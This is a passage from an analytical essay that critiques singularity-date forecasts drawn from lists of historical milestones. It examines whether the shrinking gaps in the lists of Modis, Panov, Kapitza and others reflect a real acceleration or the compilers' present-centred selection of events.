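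That figure is very rough, because individual gaps shrink by factors of 3 to 8. Still, the only outside list that reaches the computer age gives a singularity date about half a century after 2029. Modis fitted a logistic curve to Coren's list and found that change was fastest around 1860, compared with 1990 for his own milestones. He called this exceptionally good agreement for such a coarse list, but added that it must be considered fortuitous.

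### Whether the trend is levelling off

Modis's general argument for a slowdown is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. He says real growth follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential only in its early stages. He has kept to this view, titling a 2012 chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

His data support the argument less than he first suggested. In 2002 he reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential one. The two curves are almost the same until growth nears its peak, so only the last few milestones can favour one over the other, and he supplied those dates himself. The last three gaps are 125, 50 and 45 years. The final gap is hardly shorter than the one before it, which fits a curve that is levelling off. But if he had dated the last milestone to 1975, when personal computers were appearing, the gap would have halved again.

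The margins of error have the same weakness. For most milestones, Modis estimated the error from how much the lists disagreed. Milestones with only one entry, as in the last hundred years, had no disagreement to measure, so he "arbitrarily" assigned them the average error. By 2006 he thought there were too many uncertainties to take either fit seriously.

Kurzweil had written that we are near the "knee" of the curve, where exponential growth starts to look explosive. Modis also tested what this would imply. He estimated how far world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on Intel's chips had grown when they reached the knee, and got figures from 3% to 28% of the final ceiling. He concluded that the pace of milestones can increase less than a hundredfold more and will probably start to slow before 2045.

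This argument is weak for a reason Modis gives earlier in the same review. An exponential curve has no knee, because anyone can move the apparent bend by changing the vertical scale. He places the start of the world population explosion around 1950, at 28% of the ceiling, but acknowledges that some historians would place it in the seventeenth century, at 8%. It is hard to dispute that growth must meet a limit somewhere, but we can't tell when from his examples.

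### The older events

The dates of the older events are better supported. Even without Boyer's and Modis's lists, eight to eleven lists cover each period from 5 billion to 100,000 years ago. Their compilers include astronomers, biologists and palaeoanthropologists, and their disagreements suggest that many of them made their own judgements.

Kurzweil also had sources that did not come through Modis. His first chapter has another chart, "Countdown to Singularity", with its own events. The source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite specialist papers on traces of early life in Greenland, an early Jurassic relative of mammals, the last common ancestor of living primates, and *Homo sapiens* fossils from Ethiopia. They end with more general sources, which are a pictorial history of wheels, an encyclopedia of science and technology, and the Computer History Museum's timeline. Modis was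 therefore wrong to say that all the data in that chapter's graphs came from him.

Even well-dated events do not always come closer together over time. In Burenhult's dates for primates and early humans, the gaps shrink from several million years to less than 100,000. But in the list Modis adapted from Johanson and Edgar's *From Lucy to Language*, which has fourteen human ancestors and relatives between 4.4 million and 100,000 years ago, the gaps average about 300,000 years in the first half and slightly more in the second. In the UCLA table, the events from the first invertebrates to the first flowering plants come exactly 100 million years apart.

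Part of the slope on Kurzweil's chart therefore comes from combining lists on different subjects. A specialist covering 4 million years leaves shorter gaps between milestones than one covering 4 billion, even if neither finds any acceleration. Combining specialists doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the gaps also shrink enormously over time within the longer lists, such as the museum's, Heidmann's and Coren's. But while fossils can date the first known mammals, deciding whether their appearance was as important as the Internet takes judgement, and the spacing of a list depends on such judgements as much as on the dates.

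## The view that every such list converges on its compiler's own time

Every compiler judges the importance of past events from a particular date, and several critics think this is enough to explain why the gaps between milestones shrink. Recent events look large and distinct to people who live just after them, while distant ones merge into a few broad episodes. The milestones on a list therefore get closer together towards its compiler's own time, whether or not history has sped up. This effect is called present anchoring here. If it accounts for the whole pattern, a list from 1800 would have put the singularity soon after 1800, and the dates from Modis's and Panov's lists agree because both men were working within a few years of 2000.

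### A chart that stopped thirty years early

The journalist Kevin Drum raised the problem in 2005 in *The Singularity*, a short Washington Monthly post about Kurzweil's book. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that machines would match the human brain once computing became cheap enough. But he objected to the chart "Countdown to Singularity", which has the same logarithmic axes as the chart of fifteen lists. Its straight line stops about 30 years before the book came out.

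Drum extended the chart's line to the previous month. If the trend had held, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. They plainly weren't, and he asked why the singularity was still 40 years away if the chart showed it as imminent.

The week comes from the slope of the line. On this chart, the gap after an event is always roughly the same fraction of the event's age. Gaps lasted thousands of years ten thousand years ago and decades a century ago, so they should have lasted a week or two a month ago and hours a day ago. They shrink to nothing at age zero, which is whichever day the compiler counts back from.

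Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, turned this into a general argument in 2006, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800 (he died in 1790), it would have shown a singularity in 1800. He argued that the same would have happened when radio was new or when the first cities appeared, and that people drawing such charts in 3006 will again find a singularity just ahead. He called the singularity a "phantom" that appears whenever someone looks back over exponential growth.

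One of the two claims in Kelly's argument is that an exponential curve on ordinary axes seems to turn vertical near the right-hand edge of the graph, wherever that edge is. Kelly illustrates this with drawings by Philip Winston, in which a curve appears to shoot upwards at a certain year. When Winston continues the curve for another ten years and rescales the graph, the old steep part flattens and a new one appears at the new edge. This is a good objection to reading a date off a steep graph of computing power, but it does not affect the hyperbolic law, because rescaling a hyperbola does not move t*. Someone in 1800 who had the early part of Korotayev's curve would have calculated 2029, more than two centuries ahead.

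The other claim is that a chart from 1800 would have had the same shape as Kurzweil's. That depends on which events its author would have included, and Kelly doesn't try to draw it. He says that any graph with two logarithmic axes shows a singularity at the present, but this is too strong. If milestones had come every hundred years throughout history, the line on Kurzweil's axes would be flat, and the gaps between milestones would never shrink to zero. The line reaches zero at the present only if gaps are proportional to age. That proportion may come from history itself or from the compiler's choice of events.

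### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil replied to Drum by email, and Drum added the reply to his post. Kurzweil wrote that one cannot extend a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, because a logarithmic time axis cannot reach the future. He said the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. Projecting a trend, he argued, requires a linear time axis, a logarithmic scale for the growing quantity, and some evidence that growth will not hit a ceiling. He pointed to another of his charts, which shows how quickly the telephone, television and later communication technologies came into mass use. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gave Kelly the same answer and called Drum's extension "utterly invalid".

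He is right about the future, because equal steps along such an axis might mark 10 years ago, one year ago, five weeks ago and four days ago, and no number of steps reaches today, let alone 2045. But Drum extended the line only from the mid-1970s to the month before he wrote, a period in which anyone can check whether milestones came at the predicted pace. They did not, so either the acceleration had stopped by then or people need decades to recognise a milestone. Kurzweil would hardly accept the first explanation, and the second means that a list's contents depend on when its compiler lived.

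Kurzweil also told Kelly that he used "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that outsiders cannot see past, and that infinity had nothing to do with it. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but said its consequences are not the same everywhere. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million, and this doubling mattered far more, though it looks identical on a logarithmic plot.

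Kurzweil's reply successfully defends his own forecast, because he ties the singularity to a level of computing power that stays the same whoever draws the graph. Milestone lists contain no such level, so the reply cannot defend a date that comes only from the spacing of events. Kurzweil gives up any such date when he says the only point of the milestone charts is that there has been acceleration.

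Korotayev's method avoids the technical objection because he measures time back from the singularity date t*, which he estimates from the fit, instead of from the present. But a compiler who selected events from the viewpoint of 2000 could still have built a date near 2000 into the list before anyone fitted a curve to it.

### Equal memory for ever longer stretches of the past

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a list of his own and later began to doubt it. His paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts with milestones in computing. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage conceived a programmable computer about two centuries later. The work of Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Konrad Zuse followed about a century after that, in the 1930s, and the World Wide Web came another half century later, in 1990. If the intervals keep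 halving, they shrink to zero around 2040.

He then goes back 40,000 years and finds the same pattern in the main chapters of history books. He counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, putting the spread of modern humans from Africa at 512 lifetimes, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128, writing at 64 and ancient Greece at 32. The series continues to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime, or the year 2000. He allows each date an error of not much more than 10%.

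Schmidhuber then warns that he may have picked out the patterns that suited him and ignored the rest, because he was born in 1963, would very much like to witness the event, and should not expect to live long past 2040.

His alternative explanation is that people, and whole societies through their history books, may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. The period between four and eight lifetimes ago would get about as much room as the period between two and four, although it is twice as long. People would remember only a few events from each stretch, so the remembered events would always seem to come faster and faster. He thinks this may be why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near. In an updated version, Schmidhuber (2012) repeated both the convergence and the doubt without settling on either.

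A historian in 1525 could have derived a convergence around 1540 from printing, the rediscovery of America and the Reformation, three turning points within about 70 years. Schmidhuber's own list combines all three into a single entry spanning centuries, eight lifetimes before 2040, along with the Mongol Empire, the invention of guns and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution. Panov also has only one event there, the beginning of the modern period, which he dates to 1450–1550, and his next is in the 1830s. By merging the events, both men removed the shrinking gaps that would have pointed to 1540.

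Schmidhuber's example is still invented. He chose the three events because the intervals between them halve neatly, and he doesn't name the historian's other events, saying only that people have since forgotten most of them. The example shows that such a list was possible in 1525, but not that anyone would have written it.

### The curve that even selection produces

The memory rule leads to a prediction about Korotayev's curve. Suppose a compiler in 2000 picks events that are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years old. Each event is half as old as the one before, so the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of age. The gap after each event is half its age, so it is 400 years after the first, 200 after the second, and so on.

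More generally, if each event's age is the previous event's age divided by q, then

gap = age × (1 − 1/q)

Korotayev's rate is one divided by the gap, so

rate = [q / (q − 1)] / age

An event's age is the time from the event to the compiler's present, so the result is the hyperbolic law with an exponent of exactly 1, a constant C of q/(q − 1), and t* at the compiler's present. The derivation does not depend on what the events were or how fast the world was changing. If equally important events had occurred at a steady rate for 4 billion years, a compiler who kept the same number from each stretch would still get this curve.

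The spacing doesn't have to be exact. If events fall at random on the logarithmic scale, individual gaps vary widely, but the average gap is still a fixed share of the age. Panov's list has about one event for every factor of 2.7 in age. For random lists of that length and density, a rough calculation (not one from the literature) gives an exponent usually within about 0.05 of 1 and an R² of about 0.96.

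Korotayev's fits have an R² of 0.999, so the events in the real lists are spaced more evenly than chance would produce. Compilers tend to create such regularity when they merge events that are close together and look for events to fill long gaps. Modis's grouping of dates on a logarithmic scale also tends to even out the spacing. A real regularity in evolution would have the same effect, and R² can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

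The exponent limits which kind of memory could be involved. Schmidhuber mentions a second rule, under which all events older than n years together get memory proportional to 1/n. The density of remembered events would then fall with the square of their age, which makes the exponent about 2. The fitted values of 1.003 and 1.01 agree with equal memory for each doubling of age and rule out this steeper forgetting.

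Korotayev's description of the law is almost the same as Schmidhuber's memory rule, with the rate rising tenfold whenever the time to the present falls by a factor of ten. He treats the time to the present as roughly the time to the singularity, which is fair except for the last few centuries. He finds that this pattern makes perfect sense, and he republished the analysis in 2025.

The view also fits how people write about the past. A general history might give a chapter to the nineteenth century, another to the whole of the early Middle Ages, and a paragraph to the dinosaurs. Writing this way would produce the exponent of 1 that impressed Korotayev.

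### Why the dates fall after the present

In its simplest form, present anchoring predicts that t* will be the year the compiler was working. Panov's result fits this prediction closely. He submitted his paper to *Advances in Space Research* in September 2004, and his t* was 2004, give or take 15 years. Panov concluded that we live near the end of a 4-billion-year cycle of evolution, but a critic would say that his t* only reflects when he was working.

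Korotayev's dates of 2029 and 2027 are harder to explain, because each falls more than 20 years after the compiler was working.

Part of the delay arises because the lists contain few recent events. Modis has milestones 50 and 5 years before 2000 but none in between. Even spacing with a q of 2 would have put events at about 25 and 12 years before 2000. With that q, his last two milestones gave a date of 2040. Adding a milestone in 1975 would have shortened the last gap from 45 years to 20 and moved the date to 2015.

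Compilers have good reason to list few events from recent decades, because nobody can yet tell which ones will matter. If the gaps between events are proportional to age plus 30 years, instead of age itself, the same algebra puts t* 30 years after the present. We should therefore expect a cautious compiler's list to converge somewhat later than the compiler's own time.

But the delay could as easily be 10 or 50 years, and a critic who picks 30 because the fits gave 27 and 29 hasn't explained those figures. Present anchoring explains why both dates fall in the first half of this century, so we should expect rough agreement even if both lists were wrong. It doesn't explain why the dates match to within two years, which could be due to luck or to something else the lists have in common in their last few events.

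### Cutting Panov's list short

If the singularity date always falls just after the compiler's own time, a list that stops earlier should give an earlier date. Panov's list is long enough to test this. The table uses the Russian version that Korotayev analysed, taking the midpoint wherever Panov gives a range. It applies the shortcut with Panov's q of 2.67, so the time from the last milestone to the singularity is the last gap divided by 1.67. These calculations are new, and neither Panov nor Korotayev published them.

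If a list ends with the first cities and states, around 3500 BC, the event before them is the beginning of farming, around 8500 BC. Dividing the 5,000-year gap by 1.67 gives about 3,000 years, which puts the singularity around 500 BC.

| Last event kept | Date used | Last gap, in years | Resulting singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of farming | 8500 BC | 29,500 | about AD 9200 |
| First cities and states | 3500 BC | 5,000 | about 500 BC |
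| First empires and the Axial Age | 650 BC | 2,850 | about 1057 |
| Beginning of the Middle Ages | AD 515 | 1,165 | about 1213 |
| Beginning of the modern period | 1500 | 985 | about 2090 |
| Steam and electricity | 1835 | 335 | about 2036 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | 115 | about 2019 |
| Collapse of the communist bloc | 1991 | 41 | about 2016 |

Three of the lists that were cut off early support the critics. These lists end in 3500 BC, 650 BC and AD 515, and they predict singularities in antiquity and the Middle Ages, when none occurred.

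Defenders can answer this objection with the results from 1500 onwards. As the last event on the list moves from 1500 to 1991, the predicted singularity stays in the twenty-first century and moves earlier, from 2090 to 2016. If the prediction followed the forecaster's own time, it would have moved later. The list that stops in 1500 also puts the singularity 590 years after its last event, whereas Schmidhuber's historian expected the end within 15 years.

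The first row supports neither side. Farming came so long after the previous event, the flowering of art and hunting tools 40,000 years ago, that the shortcut puts the singularity more than 7,000 years into our future. The shortcut relies heavily on a single gap between events, and Panov's gaps are irregular. Most of the forecasts are too long or too short by a factor of up to about two, compared with the actual time between each last event and Panov's present.

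Both sides should expect that scatter around the present, because cutting a modern list short is very different from using a list compiled in the past. In the made-up list of events 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before 2000, every cut gives the same answer. If the list stops at the event 200 years before 2000, the last gap is 200 years, q is 2, and the time left is 200 years, which again leads to 2000. The earlier events still have the spacing that the modern compiler gave them, so the steadiness of the later results in the table cannot show that the date was already fixed in 1500. Even the value of q comes from Panov's whole list, including events that nobody in 1500 could have known about.

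The early failures call for the same caution, because someone compiling a list in AD 515 would not have written Panov's list minus its last few entries. They would have known nothing of the Cambrian explosion but a good deal about the wars and religious disputes of the previous century, some of which would surely have seemed like turning points.

Only lists compiled in earlier centuries can show what forecasters then would have concluded, and such lists are scarce. The American historian Henry Adams came close to compiling one in 1909 with *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electric phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about four. Thought would then reach its limit in 1921, 12 years after he was writing.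 He added that if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the end would come around 2025.

Adams used far fewer events and a different rule from the hyperbolic law, but his case still fits the critics' view. He placed the end just ahead of his own time, and moving his last boundary by a century moved that date by a century. One historian's result doesn't show that this is true of every list. Von Foerster's population curve doesn't settle the matter either, because it isn't a milestone list.

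### The same illusion in evolutionary rates

Biologists have studied a closely related problem for decades. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich pointed out that evolution seems to go faster when measured over shorter periods. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in changes to DNA, changes to bodies and the formation of new species.

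One explanation is that evolution really has been accelerating and that we happen to live when it is fastest. Harmon and colleagues take this seriously but doubt it, because short intervals in the fossil record also give high rates, even when they lie many millions of years in the past. They regard the pattern as mostly an artefact of how scientists measure and model change.

Some of this convergence is arithmetic. A rate is an amount of change divided by a length of time, so plotting rates against time puts time on both axes. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, explain that if the amount of change is unrelated to the length of the interval, the plot is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, which appears as a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. When they reanalysed six well-known datasets, differences in time alone accounted for more than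 99% of the variation in the relationship. Rates could rise with longer intervals only if change kept speeding up as it accumulated, which they think is unlikely to last for long in nature.

Measurement errors make the illusion stronger. A one-millimetre error in measuring a bone looks like rapid evolution when divided by ten years but is negligible when divided by a million. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested how much of the pattern could arise this way. They randomly shuffled the amounts of change in real datasets among the time intervals, so a summer's change in water fleas might be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs.

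Shuffling should have destroyed any biological trend, but the curve barely changed. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations of body size, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, and models fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. As a control, O'Meara and Beaulieu simulated 25,000 evolutionary trees with a constant rate and no errors. These produced no such hyperbola until they were shuffled too.

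In a milestone list, the amount of change is the same for every interval. Korotayev counts one milestone per gap, whether the gap lasted 50 years or a billion. O'Meara and Beaulieu note that when the amount of change is constant, a log-log plot of the rate against the interval must have a slope of −1. Korotayev plots his rates against the time left until t*, not against the gaps, so arithmetic alone does not guarantee his result, but arithmetic combined with an even selection of milestones would.

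Milestone lists allow a check like the one Harmon and colleagues made with fossils. If milestones appear rare in the distant past only because compilers look at it less closely, a detailed list of an old period should show a high rate. The list of human ancestors and relatives that Modis took from *From Lucy to Language* does show one. Its gaps average about 300,000 years, even around 4 million years ago, when the hyperbolic law with a C of 2 predicts one milestone every 2 million years. A defender can fairly object that a new species of early hominid is less important than the origin of life, but the critics distrust such judgments of importance.

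O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend using intervals of equal length. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used moving 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find that the rate was highest at present.

This does not mean that all acceleration is an illusion. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the archaeologist Charles Perreault looked for the same effect in human technology by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts, from stone points to clay pipes, with 503 in animals. Both kinds of change looked faster when measured over shorter intervals. Because older remains tend to have longer intervals between measurements, he concluded that the effect explains at least part of the apparent speed-up in more recent archaeological periods.

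A difference remained after Perreault corrected for it. Over a thousand years, a typical animal trait changes by about 6%, while a typical dimension of an artefact changes by about 42%. Change on Earth therefore did speed up when culture began to add to biology, as the compilers of milestone lists suppose. Perreault could show this because he measured how much each thing had changed, which the milestone lists do not record. His figures do not include a singularity date or depend on anyone's judgement of which events were turning points.

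## Whether separate bibliographies mean separate data

A bibliography records where a compiler read a date, but not who first established it. If an American museum's timeline and a Soviet encyclopedia article both take the age of a stone tool from the same excavation, a compiler who cites the timeline and another who cites the article are using the same measurement. When Korotayev republished his analysis in 2025, he still described Panov's events as coming from "entirely different sources". The sources do have different titles, but we have to compare the events themselves to find out whether the data differ.

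### The chronology behind both lists

Geologists all over the world divide the past into the same eras and periods. Panov names five of his 20 events after the beginnings of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras and of the Neogene and Quaternary periods. He would have found nearly the same dates for these in a Russian textbook as in an English one. Specialists in every country also study the same small number of early human fossils.

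Nine of Panov's sources are translations of Western works. One is by Karl Jaspers, the German philosopher who gave the name Axial Age to the centuries around 500 BC, when the Buddha, Socrates and other founders of religions and philosophies lived. Panov and Modis both have a milestone for that age, although Modis doesn't cite Jaspers. Modis's milestone covers democracy, the Greeks and the Buddha.

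In human history, scholars choose where one stage ends and the next begins. In *Критика обоснования ускорения истории при помощи синергетики и концепции «Большой истории»*, a critique of theories of accelerating history, the philosopher Trubitsyn (2023) argues that all such stages are conventions, though usually based on real features.

Trubitsyn's clearest case is the beginning of the Middle Ages. The fall of the western Roman Empire and the rise of Islam had little effect even on China, let alone the Americas, and the eastern empire survived for centuries. Medieval technology and daily life also differed little from those of antiquity. Trubitsyn thinks that Russian scholars see the start of the Middle Ages as a great step forward because Marxist histories taught them that feudalism was an advance on slavery. Panov knew that the usual date was centred on Europe, so he widened it to AD 400–630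 to include the rise of Islam.

Modis dates the same turning point only 45 years later, and he seems to have taken it from Sagan's calendar. The two compilers therefore reached the same milestone through different sources, a Russian scheme of history and an American book of popular science. Neither copied the other, but both inherited a division of the past that European historians had made long before.

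### The two lists side by side

The table gives ages in years before 2000, using the midpoint where Panov gives a range. For farming, it follows Modis's 2002 article rather than the later magazine version, whose figure of 19,200 years Korotayev takes to be a misprint.

| Turning point | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 11,000 | 10,500 |
| Writing and the first states | 4,907 | 5,500 |
| Axial Age | 2,437 | 2,650 |
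| Fall of Rome, rise of Islam | 1,440 | 1,485 |
| Printing and the Renaissance | 539 | 500 |
| Steam and industry | 225 | 165 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | none |
| Transistor (Modis), information economy (Panov) | 50 | 50 |
| Internet and genome (Modis), collapse of the communist bloc (Panov) | 5 | 9 |

Every event that Panov lists in the last 11,000 years has a counterpart in Modis's list. The dates in the first five pairs differ by at most about 12%. Modis's list has only one event that Panov's lacks, around 1900.

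Korotayev saw much less resemblance. He described the names for farming and the Renaissance as "distantly similar", and noted that both compilers list an event in 1950 but give it totally different names. His examples don't include the first states, the Axial Age, the fall of Rome or the industrial revolution, although he added the words "Axial Age" to Modis's entry himself.

His main evidence that the lists differ is a table covering the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago. Modis has ten events there and Panov has seven, and the two lists line up less closely. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, which Panov leaves out. Both include the separation of the human line from the other apes, but Modis dates it to 5.1 million years ago and Panov to 4.4 million. Panov also dates the use of fire to 650,000 years ago, twice as long ago as Modis does.

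The lists do differ more in that period, but the table ends just before they begin to agree closely. The next event in both is the burial of the dead, which Modis dates to 105,700 years ago and Panov to about 125,000. Art follows, which Modis dates to 35,800 years ago and Panov to 40,000. All ten of Panov's events from the first burials onwards have counterparts in Modis's list.

The period Korotayev chose also hardly affects the singularity date, t*, except through q, the factor by which the gaps shrink. The two lists differ in q, since each event in this period is about 2.2 times as recent as the one before it in Modis's list and about 2.9 times as recent in Panov's.

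### The dates that the last two events allow

The shortcut, in which the time left after the final event is the last gap divided by q − 1, shows how far agreement on recent events determines the singularity date. If a list's last two events are in 1950 and 1991, the gap is 41 years. With a q of 3, the time left is about 20 years, so the singularity falls in 2011. If the final event is in 1995 instead and q is 2, the gap and the time left are both 45 years, and the date is 2040.

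Any list whose last two events fall around 1950 and in the early 1990s, and whose gaps shrink by a factor of 2 to 3, will give a date between about 2011 and 2040. This is true whether the list starts with the Milky Way, the first cell or the first farm. Korotayev's dates of 2027 and 2029 are near the middle of that range.

Fitting a curve to a whole list can produce a date outside that list, because the earlier gaps also have some influence. In the slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev reports that Panov's own formula gives 2004 for all of planetary history but 2064 for human history alone, starting from the Middle Palaeolithic.

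The one recent event that the lists don't share turns out to matter a good deal. If we repeat Korotayev's fit without Modis's milestone of 1900, a rough calculation moves the date from 2029 to about 2047. If we add an event in 1900 to Panov's list instead, his date moves from 2027 to about 2016. (Neither figure comes from the literature.)

Making the lists more alike therefore moves their dates further apart. The dates are two years apart when only one list includes the 1900 event, about 13 when both do, and about 20 when neither does. The common chronology explains why both dates fall in the first half of this century, but not the two-year gap, which depends on a difference between the lists and looks like luck.

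### What Panov had read

Panov knew other people who believed that history accelerates, though he did not know Modis's work. In *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* (2019), an obituary of Akop Nazaretyan, Panov describes how he came to the subject in 2002 through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He read Nazaretyan's 2001 book on crises of civilisation, which was a revelation to him. He then read an earlier book, from 1991, which he says already contained the idea of a single law of acceleration for biological and social evolution. He presented his own list in November 2003.

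His bibliography also includes a 1994 book by Igor Diakonoff, a historian of the ancient Near East. Diakonoff had observed that the main phases of human history shorten in a geometric progression that ends in a singularity, though he offered no explanation. Panov calls the age of the first empires "imperial antiquity", which is also the name of one of Diakonoff's phases.

Other writers acknowledge the connection. Trubitsyn says that Panov develops the ideas of Kapitza, Nazaretyan and Diakonoff. In *Global Society as Singularity and Point*, Dobrolyubov names Diakonoff, Panov and Nazaretyan among the Russian authors who have often written about a singularity of evolution. Korotayev's slides have the heading "Panov–Diakonov singularity".

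None of this connects Panov with Modis, so it doesn't undermine Korotayev's claim that the two men worked separately. But before Panov compiled his list and calculated an endpoint, he had read that the gaps between milestones shrink, so his list can't show that a neutral cataloguer would find the same pattern.

Scientists often start with a hypothesis, which does little harm when instruments supply the data. But in a milestone list the compiler supplies the data, and a compiler who expects the next gap to be about a third of the last knows roughly where to look for an event. Trubitsyn gives an example of expectations affecting how evidence is treated. When Panov tried to extend his scheme to the chemistry that came before life, the time available on Earth was too short, so he accepted the hypothesis that life had arrived from space. Trubitsyn regards this as adjusting the facts to a beautiful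 theory.

Panov recalls that some of his own ideas later had a noticeable effect on Nazaretyan in turn. Yet Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, presents the Australian, Russian and American calculations as independent. They may have been independent of one another, but the Russian one, Panov's, was not independent of Nazaretyan, so Nazaretyan's endorsement adds little support to it.

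### Where Kapitza's periods came from

Panov's borrowing from Kapitza could matter more, because Kapitza worked on population. If Kapitza derived his division of history from the population curve, and Panov derived his from Kapitza's, then the population and milestone dates of 2027 have a common source.

Kapitza began with the same hyperbolic curve as von Foerster, on which the population is K / (t* − t). Adding up the population for every year between two dates gives the total number of years that people lived in that time:

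years lived = K × ln(time left at the start / time left at the end)

The result depends only on the ratio between the two times left until t*. So if we divide history into periods in which equal numbers of people lived, the time left falls by the same factor in each period. The periods get steadily shorter towards t*, whatever happened in them. Kapitza used a factor of e, about 2.72. With his K of 186 billion and an average life of 21 years, each period contains about 9 billion lives.

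He presented the periods as already identified by historians and anthropologists, and his formula as a description of them, but the figures suggest otherwise. His first period lasts 2.8 million years, and repeatedly dividing that by 2.72 gives the second column of this table. The third column has the lengths he printed, and the fourth has the corresponding lengths in Panov's list. All lengths are in years.

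| Period | By the formula | Kapitza | Panov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olduvai (early stone tools) | 1,035,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Chelles | 381,000 | 380,000 | 250,000 |
| Acheulean | 140,000 | 140,000 | 275,000 |
| Mousterian | 52,000 | 51,000 | 85,000 |
| End of the Old Stone Age | 19,000 | 20,000 | 29,500 |
| Neolithic | 7,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Ancient world | 2,600 | 2,500 | 4,015, in two parts |
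| Middle Ages | 940 | 1,000 | 985 |
| Modern period | 350 | 340 | 335 |
| Industrial period | 130 | 125 | 115 |

Kapitza's period lengths match the formula almost exactly, even in the Stone Age, where excavations could never give such precise results. He dates the start of the Acheulean, a tradition of making hand axes, to 220,000 years ago. Panov dates it to 400,000 years ago, and archaeologists now date the earliest Acheulean tools to about 1.7 million years ago. It seems clear that Kapitza calculated the lengths from his population model and gave them familiar names.

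Trubitsyn reaches a similar conclusion without this arithmetic. He argues that Kapitza fitted the stages of history to the demographic model. He adds that most estimates of ancient populations are themselves calculated, so nobody can be sure that a given period contained 9 billion lives rather than 6 or 12 billion.

Panov's older periods, however, differ from Kapitza's. Some are nearly twice as long, others are shorter, and he adds a boundary at the Axial Age. He uses the same sequence of Stone Age names, but he could have found those in the Soviet encyclopedia. Both men also have a boundary 4.4 million years ago, where Kapitza's population curve starts. The fossils are enough to explain Panov's date without borrowing from Kapitza, since *From Lucy to Language*, one of Modis's sources, also begins its list of human ancestors 4.4 million years ago.

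After AD 500, Panov's periods are very close to Kapitza's. The years 500 and 1500 could come from any European textbook, but the next boundary is less usual. Kapitza puts it in 1840, and Panov puts it in the 1830s. Panov calls it the second industrial revolution because he counts the workshops and printing presses of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries as the first. He gives his own reasons for the date, mechanised industry and the telegraph, so he may not have taken it from Kapitza.

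Even if he did, it has little effect on the result. When we replace Panov's date of 1835 with Modis's 1775 and repeat Korotayev's fit, t* moves by only a year or two. Panov's last two events, in 1950 and 1991, influence t* much more, and they differ from Kapitza's last two boundaries, in 1965 and 2007. Panov does not seem to have taken the singularity year from Kapitza, though he may have taken the expectation that periods shrink by a steady factor.

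This makes it harder to count the population curve as support for the steady shrinking of the gaps in human history. Panov (2015), in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, presents von Foerster's and Kapitza's results alongside his own as different arguments for almost the same date. Von Foerster's calculation used no milestones, so it is separate from Panov's. But Kapitza's refines the same population curve, so the two count as one argument, and Panov had studied that argument before he made his list of milestones.

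### Accurate dates and agreed choices

A defender of the two lists can reply that they may share a chronology because it is accurate, in which case sharing it is no reason to distrust their agreement. Dates as recent as 1950 and 1991 are not in doubt, and errors in the older ones hardly affect t*. This is a good answer for the dates themselves, because no plausible mistake in the standard chronology could have produced both 2027 and 2029.

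The defence can also cover the choice of events. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev considers the Weber–Fechner law of psychology, which holds that people perceive differences in proportion rather than in absolute size. He accepts that this can produce a hyperbolic series of milestones, but concludes that the pattern in both lists comes mainly from a real acceleration. On that view, the compilers chose the same events because those events really were turning points.

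For some events this is convincing. Farming and steam power changed how many people a region could feed and how much energy they used, and we can measure both changes without relying on historians' judgment. A careful compiler would probably include them. The agreement about the fall of Rome is much weaker evidence, since a Chinese historian would have had little reason to divide world history at that point.

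Accurate dates are also not enough to establish a gap. To say that 41 years separate two milestones, a compiler must know when each event happened and judge that both belong on the list and that nothing between them does. The first Moon landing and the first microprocessor both fall between 1950 and 1991, and an accurate chronology cannot show that they mattered less than the collapse of the communist bloc.

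Panov admitted something close to this in a passage that Trubitsyn quotes. He says the analysis is difficult above all because the difference between phases has no explicit definition that doesn't depend on expert opinion. Trubitsyn thinks Panov underestimates the problem. He doubts that the Middle Ages, computers or the end of the Cold War belong in the same series as the origin of life, and suspects that each generation overrates the events of its own time.

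The final pair of events fits that suspicion. Modis, in Geneva, chose the Internet and the human genome. Panov, in Moscow, chose the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information. Each picked a development of the 1990s that looked momentous from where he lived, and each ended up with a gap of about 40 years after 1950. Their dates are only four years apart, but they did not simply look up the same event in the same accurate chronology.

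## How much freedom the compilers had in choosing, grouping and dating events

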